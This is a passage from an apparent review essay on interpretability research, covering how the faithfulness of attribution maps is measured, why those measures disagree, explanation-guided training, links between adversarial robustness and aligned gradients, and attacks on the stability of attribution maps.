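A low overlap score can therefore mean that the map is wrong or that the model uses other parts of the image. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish three types of brain tumour in MRI scans. It identified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the map's highest-scoring pixel lay inside the tumour in only 7% of those scans. Earlier work on the same dataset had found that the rest of the image also indicates the tumour type, partly through the choice of slice and the surrounding anatomy. The maps may therefore have been correct, but the overlap score cannot show whether they were.

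To measure correctness, researchers change the input and run the model again. Write s(x) for the model's confidence in its original prediction and R for the set of words that an explanation highlights. Two common scores are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed, so the model relied on them. Low sufficiency means that confidence barely drops when only those words remain, so they were nearly enough for the prediction by themselves. For images, the deletion test removes pixels from highest to lowest score, and the insertion test adds them in the same order to a blank or blurred image.

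These tests don't depend on what people expect, but they can be unreliable because an image with missing pixels may be unlike anything the model has seen. Wang and Wang deleted pixels from photographs in the order given by Grad-CAM, a standard attribution method, and then in random order, which made the network's performance fall faster. By the logic of the test, the random order explained the network better than Grad-CAM did. A more likely reason for the faster drop is that scattered holes damage the whole picture, while Grad-CAM's deletions leave much of it intact.

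### When measures of correctness disagree

Even when the altered inputs cause no trouble, the measures can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this with a small model with four features that outputs 20 when all are switched on. Switching off the first, second, third or fourth feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. The paper compares three attributions on infidelity (the forecast error, here with one feature removed at a time) and on the two scores above, applied to each attribution's two highest-scoring features.

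| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First, second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second, third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third, fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one measure because the features interact. The first feature matters a great deal while the other three are on, but the first and second alone produce an output of only 1, so they are far from sufficient. Removing the third and fourth together lowers the output by 19, although the effects of removing each separately add up to only 3. The model isn't otherwise strange, since switching a feature on never lowers its output. Jacovi and Goldberg had noted that such removal tests assume the parts of an input contribute independently, which they don't here.

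Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to an ambiguity in the explanations. One reader may take the highlighted words to be necessary for the model's output, while another may take them to be sufficient, and one of these claims can be true when the other is false. An explanation is therefore correct or incorrect only under a particular reading, and the right reading depends on what people will use the explanation for.

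Loan refusals show why this matters. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a method related to SHAP. It takes the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved applicant, and divides it among the possible factors. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3, and recent credit enquiries by 2.5.

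The method splits the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries instead. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. The notice divides responsibility correctly, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should check. If the record of credit use contained an error, for example, the notice would give the applicant no reason to look for it.

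Such conflicts may be less common in practice than these examples suggest. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on models that process documents, using 17 measures and eight datasets. Several measures of correctness showed moderate to strong agreement, although two measures, one of them a version of infidelity, gave unreliable results. This agreement is not conclusive, because measures that all remove parts of the input may share the same faults. Occlusion, which performed best overall, also works by covering parts of the input and recording how the output changes.

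The three measures in the table differ on which attribution best describes the model, but none of them depends on what people would have marked. Their disagreement therefore doesn't support using human alignment to measure correctness, and the negative part of Jacovi and Goldberg's argument still holds.

Jacovi and Goldberg's positive proposal is harder to defend. They want researchers to evaluate correctness explicitly and separately from alignment. Because every explanation simplifies the model, they expect it to be wrong for some inputs, so they call for degrees of correctness instead of a binary verdict. But this requires a scale, and the 2026 results show that the choice of scale can determine which explanation ranks highest. Their own follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, calls the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". It proposes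 that an explanation should describe the causes of a decision accurately and also fit the way people will interpret it. People then have a role in deciding what an explanation must get right, but still not in judging whether it succeeds.

### The reply that aligned explanations are easier to understand

Zhou and colleagues reply that alignment can still decide between two equally correct explanations, because people understand the better-aligned one more easily. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) makes the stronger claim that an explanation must be aligned to be intelligible. That seems too strong. Zhou and colleagues note that people can also come to understand a model by having their expectations corrected, for instance when they discover that punctuation affects its predictions. Similarly, a map that highlights a watermark would be easy to understand, even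 though it is far from what a radiologist expects.

The more modest reply assumes that someone can show that two explanations are equally correct. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, no two attributions tie on any of the three measures, and which one of each pair is better depends on the measure. A developer who found a tie on one measure would have to show that this measure was the one that mattered for the explanation's use.

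It also assumes that equally correct explanations do equal harm where they are wrong. Two perfectly correct explanations of the watermark model would both highlight the watermark, so they would be about equally aligned. But real explanations are imperfect, and two that are equally correct overall can err in different places. One might give too much weight to the lungs and the other to an empty corner of the image. The first is better aligned, so choosing by alignment could mean choosing the error that is harder for a radiologist to notice.

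Finally, in the reply, alignment is a way to choose between existing explanations. If developers instead train a model to produce aligned explanations, the training may change the explanations without changing what the model relies on.

### Training models to give approved explanations

In explanation-guided learning, developers train a model to make correct predictions and also to have explanations that match ones people have approved. The training procedure minimises

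prediction error + λ · (mismatch with the approved explanation)

where λ sets how much the second part counts. The hope is that a network whose attribution map must stay on the lungs will learn to use the lungs.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this hope with artificial images. They pasted pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset onto photographs from another dataset, CIFAR-10, and trained networks to identify the clothing. Because they had placed the clothing themselves, they had an exact outline of it in every image, which they used as the approved explanation.

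Dembinsky and colleagues then planted one of three shortcuts in the images: a coloured square in the top-left corner, a kind of background photograph associated with each item, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. With ten kinds of item, a random shortcut would match 10% of the time. They trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, from scratch and adapted a vision transformer that already had general training on photographs. They compared four additions to the training, separately and all together.

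| Training objective | What it requires of the network |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classify the object correctly on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | Give no confident answer when the object is covered |
| Invariance | Keep attributions from falling outside the object |
| Alignment | Match the attribution map to the object's outline |

Sufficiency and uncertainty use the outline to change the training images, while invariance and alignment use it to constrain the attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues computed these attributions from input gradients during training.

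They measured four outcomes. The first was accuracy on test images with random shortcuts, where a network that depends on the shortcut does badly. The second was what the network relied on, which they calculated as its accuracy on images containing only the object minus its accuracy on images containing only the shortcut. The third was human alignment, measured as the share of attribution that fell on the object, according to six attribution methods. The fourth was correctness, which they measured by deleting pixels in n steps and computing

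DDS = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1) / n)³

DDS stands for decaying degradation score. Mᵢ is 1 if the network still makes its original prediction after i steps of deleting the highest-scoring pixels first, and 0 if it doesn't. Lᵢ is defined the same way, but with the lowest-scoring pixels deleted first. If the attribution is correct, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second, which gives a high total. The cubed factor gives early steps the most weight. With twenty steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth about 0.17.

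Constraining the attributions raised the share of attribution on the object, its direct aim, by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on the object alone (sufficiency) raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and made the network rely more on the object, but improved the attribution maps only modestly. Uncertainty rarely helped.

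The differences between attribution methods suggest that the maps changed more than the network did. Alignment rose most clearly for the three gradient-based methods, which resemble the method used in training. It rose less, and less consistently, for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which alter the image and measure the effect on the output.

Sufficiency worked best for the corner patch and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the item. Cutting out the object removes both shortcuts, but not a tint that also covers the object. When the training images contained no shortcut, no objective produced a noteworthy gain. Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the test with random shortcuts and reported the gain on that same test, so the accuracy gains, including the already unimpressive 1.6 points, may be slightly too high.

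Neither approach reliably raised measured correctness. The invariance and alignment objectives improved it in some cases, mainly for gradient-based maps of the convolutional network. When backgrounds matched 95% of the time, the sufficiency objective made that network more accurate and more reliant on the object, but measured correctness fell for all six attribution methods. Guided training improved measured correctness more often in the transformer, in several cases from a lower starting point, but no objective was consistently best.

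Dembinsky and colleagues relate these results to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. They don't reject explanation-guided learning altogether, since constraints on attributions may still help when the target reflects known causes, such as the stress field around a crack tip, and not just a hand-drawn outline. Their images are artificial, and natural shortcuts may be harder to separate from the object.

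Akter and colleagues found a similar gap between alignment and correctness in real brain scans. They added an objective that encourages attribution maps to move with the image when it is flipped or cropped, and did not use the tumour outlines in training. The highest-scoring pixel lay inside the tumour in 36.02% of scans, up from 27.24%, and the share of attribution inside it rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third score, based on removing whole regions, stayed at 0.57. These score changes are about as large as the variation between groups of patients. The study therefore gives no good evidence that correctness changed in either direction, even though alignment clearly rose.

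The hardest result to interpret in Dembinsky and colleagues' experiment comes from the convolutional network with a corner patch that matched 95% of the time. When they combined all four objectives, measured correctness fell across the attribution methods, even though other results suggested the training had worked. Accuracy with random shortcuts rose, the network became better at classifying the object alone and worse at guessing the item from the patch alone, and the attribution maps shifted substantially towards the object.

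Before the guided training, the network relied on the patch and the maps highlighted it. Deleting the patch changed the prediction, so the maps scored well for correctness, even though relying on the patch was undesirable. The training reduced this reliance without eliminating it. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps shifted further towards the object than the network's behaviour did, so the maps understated how much the patch still mattered, and the deletion test detected the difference.

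The way the score is calculated allows another explanation. The first few deletions carry the most weight and can remove a small patch entirely, so a correct map can easily score well on a network that depends on one. Evidence spread over a whole item of clothing takes longer to delete, so the prediction may not change in the early steps, and the score would be lower even if the map ranked the pixels just as accurately. Comparing scores between two networks cannot distinguish these explanations. The tests with the patch alone are more direct, because they show how well the network still performs with only the shortcut, whatever its attribution maps look like.

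## The view that robust models bring the properties together

In explanation-guided learning, developers train directly for better attribution maps. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, obtained better-looking maps without training for them. They trained image classifiers to withstand adversarial examples and then displayed the input gradients. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that a person would notice. The researchers had only scaled and clipped the gradients for display.

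They also altered images step by step in the direction that most increased each network's error, making much larger changes than the attacks used in training. The result looked like the original picture with added noise for an ordinary network, but often looked like a picture of another class for a robust one.

One change to the model therefore improved both the human alignment of attributions and the plausibility of counterfactuals, with the same simple explanation method throughout. This suggests that a noisy attribution map may correctly explain a network that responds to patterns people can't see. If so, the solution is to change the network rather than the explanation method.

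### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, where L measures the error on an image x with label y. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after someone has altered each image in the most damaging way:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here δ is the alteration and Δ is the set of permitted alterations, for instance all those that change no pixel by more than a small amount ε. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the developer solves the outer minimisation.

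Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so developers alternate between the two problems. For each image, they take several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving back inside Δ whenever a step leaves it. They then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, and repeat with the next batch.

This objective includes an assumption about people, although it does not involve explanations. Tsipras and colleagues point out that Δ contains changes that people would be expected to ignore. A network that learns to ignore them too has learned something about human vision that the labels alone do not provide.

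### An example with two features

A model with two inputs shows how robustness could improve attributions and counterfactuals together. Suppose that its score is

x₁ + 10·x₂

and that it answers "yes" when the score is above zero. In real data, x₁ has a standard deviation of 1, while x₂ barely varies, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The input (−1, 0) has a score of −1, so the answer is "no".

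The gradient is (1, 10). It correctly gives x₂ ten times as much weight as x₁, because the score moves ten times as far for the same change in x₂. But a typical variation in x₂ moves the score by only 0.1, compared with 1 for x₁, so someone who knows the data would expect x₁ to matter more.

The shortest way to change the answer is to follow the gradient to the boundary, where the score is zero. This leads to (−1, 0) + (1, 10)/101, or about (−0.99, 0.099). x₁ has hardly changed, but x₂ is now about ten standard deviations from its average. The new point is close to the original but unlike any realistic input.

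Now suppose that the weights are (1, 0) instead.

| Weights | Attribution | Nearest boundary point | Distance from input | Value of x₂ there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | Mostly on x₂ | (−0.99, 0.099) | 0.1 | Ten standard deviations from average |
| (1, 0) | All on x₁ | (0, 0) | 1 | Typical |

Adversarial training favours the second set of weights. An attacker who can move each feature by up to ε can shift the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 11ε for the first model and ε for the second. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can flip the first model's answer but not the second's. If x₂ doesn't help to predict the label, the model can ignore it without losing accuracy.

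Both explanations are correct for both models. The first model is very sensitive to a direction in which real data hardly vary, which makes its attribution badly aligned and its counterfactual implausible. Removing that sensitivity fixes both problems but makes the counterfactual ten times further away.

The example is not evidence about explanation stability, because a linear model has the same gradient at every input, so its attributions are perfectly stable whether or not it is robust. The example also assumes that people think x₁ should matter. If x₁ were a hospital's watermark and x₂ a faint sign of disease, the robust model would have the simpler explanation, but it would be relying on the watermark, which is a worse reason for a prediction.

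### Robustness to unrealistic changes

Most arrangements of pixels look like static, so realistic images occupy only a small region of pixel space, called the data manifold. Some small changes to a realistic image produce another realistic image, and the rest move it off the manifold. In the two-feature example, the manifold is roughly the x₁ axis.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use this distinction to explain why robust networks have meaningful gradients. They define two properties. A model f is off-manifold robust if little of its response to random noise u comes from the part of the noise that leads off the manifold, u_off:

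E[ ( f(x + u_off) − f(x) )² ] / E[ ( f(x + u) − f(x) )² ] ≤ ρ₁

Its gradient is aligned with the manifold if little of the gradient points off it, where ∇ₒₙf is the part that stays on it:

‖∇f(x) − ∇ₒₙf(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂

Their main theorem is that these are the same property, with ρ₁ = ρ₂, for very small normally distributed noise. In the two-feature example, both ratios are 100/101 (about 0.99) for the weights (1, 10) and 0 for the weights (1, 0).

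The theorem follows almost directly from calculus, since the gradient determines how a model responds to very small changes. The account depends more on two further claims, which Srinivas and colleagues support with arguments and experiments but do not fully prove.

Part of this view is that ordinary robust training produces off-manifold robustness in particular, even though such training usually penalises sensitivity in every direction alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification task explains this, because a network needs some sensitivity to realistic changes to tell the classes apart but can lose its sensitivity to unrealistic changes without becoming less accurate. For linear models, they note that a penalty on large weights removes all off-manifold sensitivity when the data lie in a flat subspace.

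The other claim is that people find a gradient meaningful exactly when it lies on what Srinivas and colleagues call the signal manifold. The signal is the part of an image that carries information about the label, such as the cat in a photograph with a random background. They prove that the best possible classifier, one based on the true distribution of images in each class, would have gradients only on the signal.

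To test the account, they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training at many strengths. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. To measure alignment, they compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The diffusion model's gradients indicate how to make a picture more typical of its class.

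With little robust training, the networks were more sensitive to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones. As Srinivas and colleagues strengthened the training, sensitivity to unrealistic changes fell, sensitivity to realistic ones stayed about the same, and the gradients became more similar to the diffusion model's. Beyond a certain point, the networks became insensitive to realistic changes too, and both accuracy and similarity to the diffusion model's gradients fell steeply. So even on this account, more robustness does not always make explanations better.

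The signal is whatever predicts the label in the data, which may not be what people expect. In the COVID-19 X-rays it includes the watermark, so even the best possible classifier would have a gradient that highlights it. Adversarial training discourages reliance on patterns that are too faint to see, but it may not discourage reliance on visible shortcuts like the watermark, because an attacker limited to faint changes cannot erase a bold mark.

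### Training for aligned gradients without attacks

If robustness and aligned gradients have a common cause, training for aligned gradients might also make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks on unaltered images only, with the objective

classification loss + λ · Σ over classes c of [ 1 − cos( ∇f_c(x), g(x, c) ) ]

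Here f_c is the network's score for class c, and g(x, c) is a direction in which the image x should change to look more like that class. The cosine is 1 when the gradient points in exactly that direction. The penalty depends on the gradient's direction, not its length, which matters because penalising long gradients is already known to make networks more robust.

Ganz and colleagues tried four sources for the target directions. The three crude ones gave directions that pointed from the image towards one arbitrary example of the class, the average of all the class's training images, or the most similar example in a limited sample. For the fourth, they used a diffusion model, taking the direction that makes a picture more realistic as a member of the class and subtracting the direction that makes it more realistic in general.

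They then attacked the networks in two ways, limiting either the overall size of the change (L2) or the change to each pixel (L∞). The table gives the accuracy of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10.

| Training | No attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to one example | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
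| Aligned to nearest example | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned to diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

All four kinds of aligned training made the networks substantially robust to L2 attacks, although none of them were trained on attacked images. Raising λ made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust. For a vision transformer trained from scratch, training with the diffusion targets gave 61.0% accuracy under L2 attack, compared with 43.0% for L2 adversarial training.

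These results support a link in both directions, but leave some doubt about whether it depends much on human perception. Aligning gradients towards the blurry average of thousands of pictures gave 47.3% accuracy under L2 attack, most of the way to the 55.4% achieved with the diffusion model. Perhaps the gradient only needs to point consistently towards the other class, because this keeps the boundary away from the data. In a two-dimensional experiment by Ganz and colleagues, the boundary moved away from the data and accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 75.5%.

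### Networks that limit how fast the score can change

Developers can also build robustness into a network. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2023), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, studied networks whose score never changes by more than the input does:

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖ for all inputs x and z

Developers can enforce this by constraining the weights of every layer. The sign of the score gives the class, so the size of the score guarantees a degree of robustness. For example, changing the class of an image with a score of 3 requires moving the image a distance of at least 3.

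For two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the training procedure minimises

(average score of negatives) − (average score of positives) + λ · E[ max(0, m − y·f(x)) ]

The first two terms drive the average scores of the two classes as far apart as the constraint allows. The last term penalises any image whose score isn't on the correct side of zero by at least a margin m.

This loss is related to optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Here the distributions are the two classes of images, and the plan with the least movement pairs each positive image x with a negative image z. Because of the constraint, the scores of a pair can differ by at most the distance between the two images. By a classical theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the largest possible gap between the classes' average scores equals the average distance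 between paired images under this plan.

To achieve that gap, the network must give the two images in practically every pair scores that differ by the full amount allowed. This is possible only if the score falls at the maximum rate all along the straight line from x to z. The gradient at x must therefore lie along that line, and moving against it leads from a positive image towards its negative partner.

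Serrurier and colleagues prove that this remains true with the margin term. They also prove that if there is a gap between the classes and the margin is small enough, the nearest adversarial example lies on the same line, at a distance of |f(x)|. The attack is then also a step towards the other class, so they regard it as a counterfactual explanation.

The proof applies to a perfectly trained network, and it doesn't guarantee a plausible counterfactual. The boundary lies partway along a straight line between two images, so the image there is a blend of the two, and a blend of two photographs can look like a double exposure. Serrurier and colleagues continue past the boundary and show convincing changes to digits, clothes and faces, such as opening a closed mouth. Their changes to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, are less clear. They suggest that it may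 be hard to define a transport plan for every pair of so many classes.

Serrurier and colleagues' strongest evidence about human alignment comes from ClickMe, a dataset that records which parts of ImageNet pictures people consider important for recognising the object. They ranked the pixels by the size of the gradient, compared this ranking with people's, and adjusted the result for how well people agree with each other. Although they used no human maps in training, their network's maps matched people's better than the maps of more than 100 other networks, including one trained specifically to match human maps.

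The transport network's gradient maps also scored better on other properties. On ImageNet, Serrurier and colleagues measured correctness by replacing groups of pixels with noise and correlating the drop in the network's score with each group's total attribution. The correlation was 0.240 for the transport network and 0.004 for an ordinary one. The disagreement between the maps of nearby images, where 0 means identical rankings, was 0.60 for the transport network, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary one.

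These results are consistent with a shared cause. A gradient always describes the effect of tiny changes correctly, but replacing pixels with noise is a large change. When the score cannot change abruptly, the gradient may stay reasonably accurate for larger changes. Zhou similarly argued that understandability depends more on the model than on the explanation method. Still, a correlation of 0.240 is low, so even these maps predict the effects of large changes poorly.

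### Tests of the claim

Much of the early evidence came from researchers inspecting images by eye. Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments "only exploratory". Ganz and colleagues also judged alignment by eye, because they knew of no established measure. Srinivas and colleagues used a diffusion model in place of human judgement.

A map can look tidy for reasons that have little to do with what people consider important. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) studied why the maps of robust networks highlight so few pixels. In the two-feature example, an attacker could shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Lunk and colleagues prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training. As the dataset and the network grow and the attacks shrink,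 training selects one of the most accurate classifiers, favouring one that is simple and whose gradients have a small sum of absolute values.

Penalising that sum tends to push many values to zero, but training penalises it only when the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately. In their experiments, training against such attacks made the gradients sparser, while training against attacks with a limited overall size did not. Srinivas and colleagues found better-aligned gradients with the second kind of attack too, so sparsity cannot fully explain the improved alignment. But someone judging maps by eye could easily confuse sparsity with alignment.

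Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from 1 to 5. Adversarial training raised the average rating from 2.08 to 2.99 for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision, and from 2.02 to 3.08 for trust in the classification.

The increase in trust is worrying because adversarial training had made the networks less accurate. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST and from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10, the two datasets in the study. Participants, who did not know which network had produced which map, placed more trust in networks that made about twice as many mistakes. They found the gradient maps more convincing, but the maps' measured correctness hardly changed, going from 0.22 to 0.21 on one dataset and from 0.20 to 0.23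 on the other.

Bhusal and colleagues' results on explanation stability are also mixed. After adversarial training, the maps changed less when the researchers added noise to the image. But they changed more relative to the change in the network's output on all three datasets tested. Robust training shrinks the change in output, so part of this increase may come from dividing by a smaller number. Even with a robust network, someone may be able to alter the map on purpose.

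Counterfactuals also raise the question of whether robust networks draw class boundaries where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers put in different classes. One might favour "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

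The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each of the four classifiers did so 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The two classifiers in a pair always disagreed, so one of them had to match each person's choice, and their average had to be 50%. The result therefore shows only that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others.

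Reznik and colleagues' results for 17 robust classifiers that they had not used to make the pictures are more informative. On average, these classifiers agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not agree with participants more often. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a classifier only very close to real images. It doesn't determine where the boundaries lie further away, where a search for counterfactuals may have to look.

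The study did not include ordinary classifiers, so it doesn't show that robust training fails to bring networks closer to people. Reznik and colleagues mention earlier experiments with small, simple images in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Robust networks could be closer to people than ordinary networks and still differ from people a lot.

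Comparisons across many models also suggest a modest link between robustness and similarity to human and animal vision. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) measured both in 118 vision models. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1%, and only under the weakest attack. Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, especially tests of whether a model recognises objects by shape or by texture.

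*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions in which natural images vary with the main directions in which the images that a network assigns to a class vary. The two sets of directions matched about as well as expected by chance for standard networks, and only slightly better for the most robust ones.

### The cost in accuracy

In the two-feature example, the model could ignore x₂ without losing accuracy because x₂ was useless. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which the fragile features are useful. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, and many others are each weakly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them barely predicts the label, but their average predicts it correctly more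 than 99% of the time.

An attacker who shifts each faint feature by 0.06 reverses that average, and the classifier is then wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier for this task faces a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. If its ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy cannot exceed 19% under attack.

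Real networks often lose accuracy too, though not always. Serrurier and colleagues' ImageNet network was 67% accurate, compared with 75% for an ordinary one. Doubling its number of weights raised its accuracy only to 70%. *Pay attention to your loss* argues that networks with this constraint can be as accurate as ordinary ones and can fit arbitrarily difficult boundaries. In Ganz and colleagues' experiments, the vision transformer trained with diffusion targets was 85.8% accurate on unattacked images, compared with 80.5% for the ordinary one. They suggest that the extra objective helped because the dataset was small for such a flexible network.

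When a robust model is less accurate, the lost accuracy affects how much its clearer explanation is worth. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, a correct attribution for the more accurate classifier would be spread over 10,000 weakly predictive features, and few people could learn anything from it. The robust classifier is easy to explain because it ignores those features. Someone who needs to understand the decisions may reasonably accept a loss of about four percentage points in accuracy, but they have to use the robust classifier to get the clearer explanation.

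A clear explanation of a robust model does not explain a standard one. Suppose a hospital diagnoses patients with a standard network but shows doctors the attribution maps of a robust network trained on the same X-rays. The two networks might give the same diagnosis but base it on different parts of the image. The doctors would then see a sensible map that doesn't show which parts the standard network used.

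## Whether similar inputs should receive similar explanations

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) imagine a network that classifies two identical-looking tissue images as malignant, but whose attribution maps highlight different parts of the tissue. They consider this a serious problem even though both classifications are right, because a doctor may use the map to decide where to take a biopsy.

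*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives two more general reasons for wanting explanations to be stable. First, an explanation that is supposed to hold around an input, and not just at that exact input, should stay roughly constant nearby. Second, people use explanations as simple stand-ins for the model to predict what it would do with a slightly different input, which works only if the explanation still applies there.

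### Attacks on attribution maps

Ghorbani and colleagues searched for pairs of images like the doctor's. For an image x, they looked for a small change δ that would

maximise D( I(x), I(x + δ) )

without changing the prediction or altering any pixel by more than ε. Here I(x) is the attribution map and D measures how much two maps differ. The search resembles an ordinary adversarial attack, except that each step changes the map as much as possible instead of raising the network's error. After 300 steps, they kept the image with the most altered map among those whose prediction had stayed the same.

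Many networks are made of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece, so a search based on tiny changes has no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore searched with a smooth approximation of the network and then tested the resulting images on the original network.

The attack has three versions. The first lowers the scores of the highest-ranked pixels, the second moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third raises the scores in a region the attacker chooses. The third version moved the highlights in a picture of a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

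The main test used 512 ImageNet pictures that a standard network classified correctly, and three attribution methods based on gradients or similar calculations. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8 (brightness usually runs from 0 to 255), on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The deliberate attacks changed the explanations far more, without significantly changing the network's confidence.

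The 30% figure exaggerates what a viewer would notice. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mainly disturbed small areas with high scores. The shift in the centre of mass matched the visible change better than the overlap in top pixels did. Noise therefore changes how the pixels rank, while a deliberate attack can move the highlights to another object.

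They explain the attacks' success by the network's curvature. Linear models are immune, since their gradient never changes. For other models, a small change δ alters the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each part of the gradient changes as each input changes. If the model applies a curve g to a weighted sum w·x, each pixel's score changes by the proportion

(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

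If each pixel can change by at most ε, w·δ can reach ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in an attack on a linear model's score. This sum tends to grow with the number of pixels, which means invisible changes to individual pixels can add up to a large total effect.

The formula explains only part of the result. It gives the same proportional change for every pixel, so in this simple model the whole map gets stronger or weaker but its pattern stays the same. The attack also changes the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues show that in more complex networks, the direction that most alters the map can be at right angles to the one that most alters the prediction. An attacker can then change the map without changing the prediction.

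### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola propose a measure of instability that works for any explanation made of numbers. Writing e(x) for the explanation at input x, they estimate

L(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input within a neighbourhood, whereas Yeh and colleagues' measure uses only the change in the explanation. When the features are categories, which cannot change by small amounts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum over real examples that lie close together.

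No single value of L is ideal, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it to compare methods. The methods' attributions must be on a common scale, because doubling every score doubles L. Searching for the worst x′ is slow, so they allowed 200 evaluations per input for most methods and 40 for LIME and SHAP. The true maximum may therefore be higher than the estimate.

They found that most methods were unstable, and that methods that alter the input and observe the output were less stable than gradient-based ones. When they added noise to a handwritten digit, the network's confidence barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, in some cases dramatically. They also slightly altered a photograph of a bull mastiff. The network gave that breed almost the same probability for both images (0.7308 against 0.7307), but the gradient map looked very different.

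### A decision tree whose explanations should differ

A high L is not always a fault, because a decision tree may switch to different features at a threshold. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the tree first checks whether a feature is above or below 3, and two inputs differ only in that feature, which is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other.

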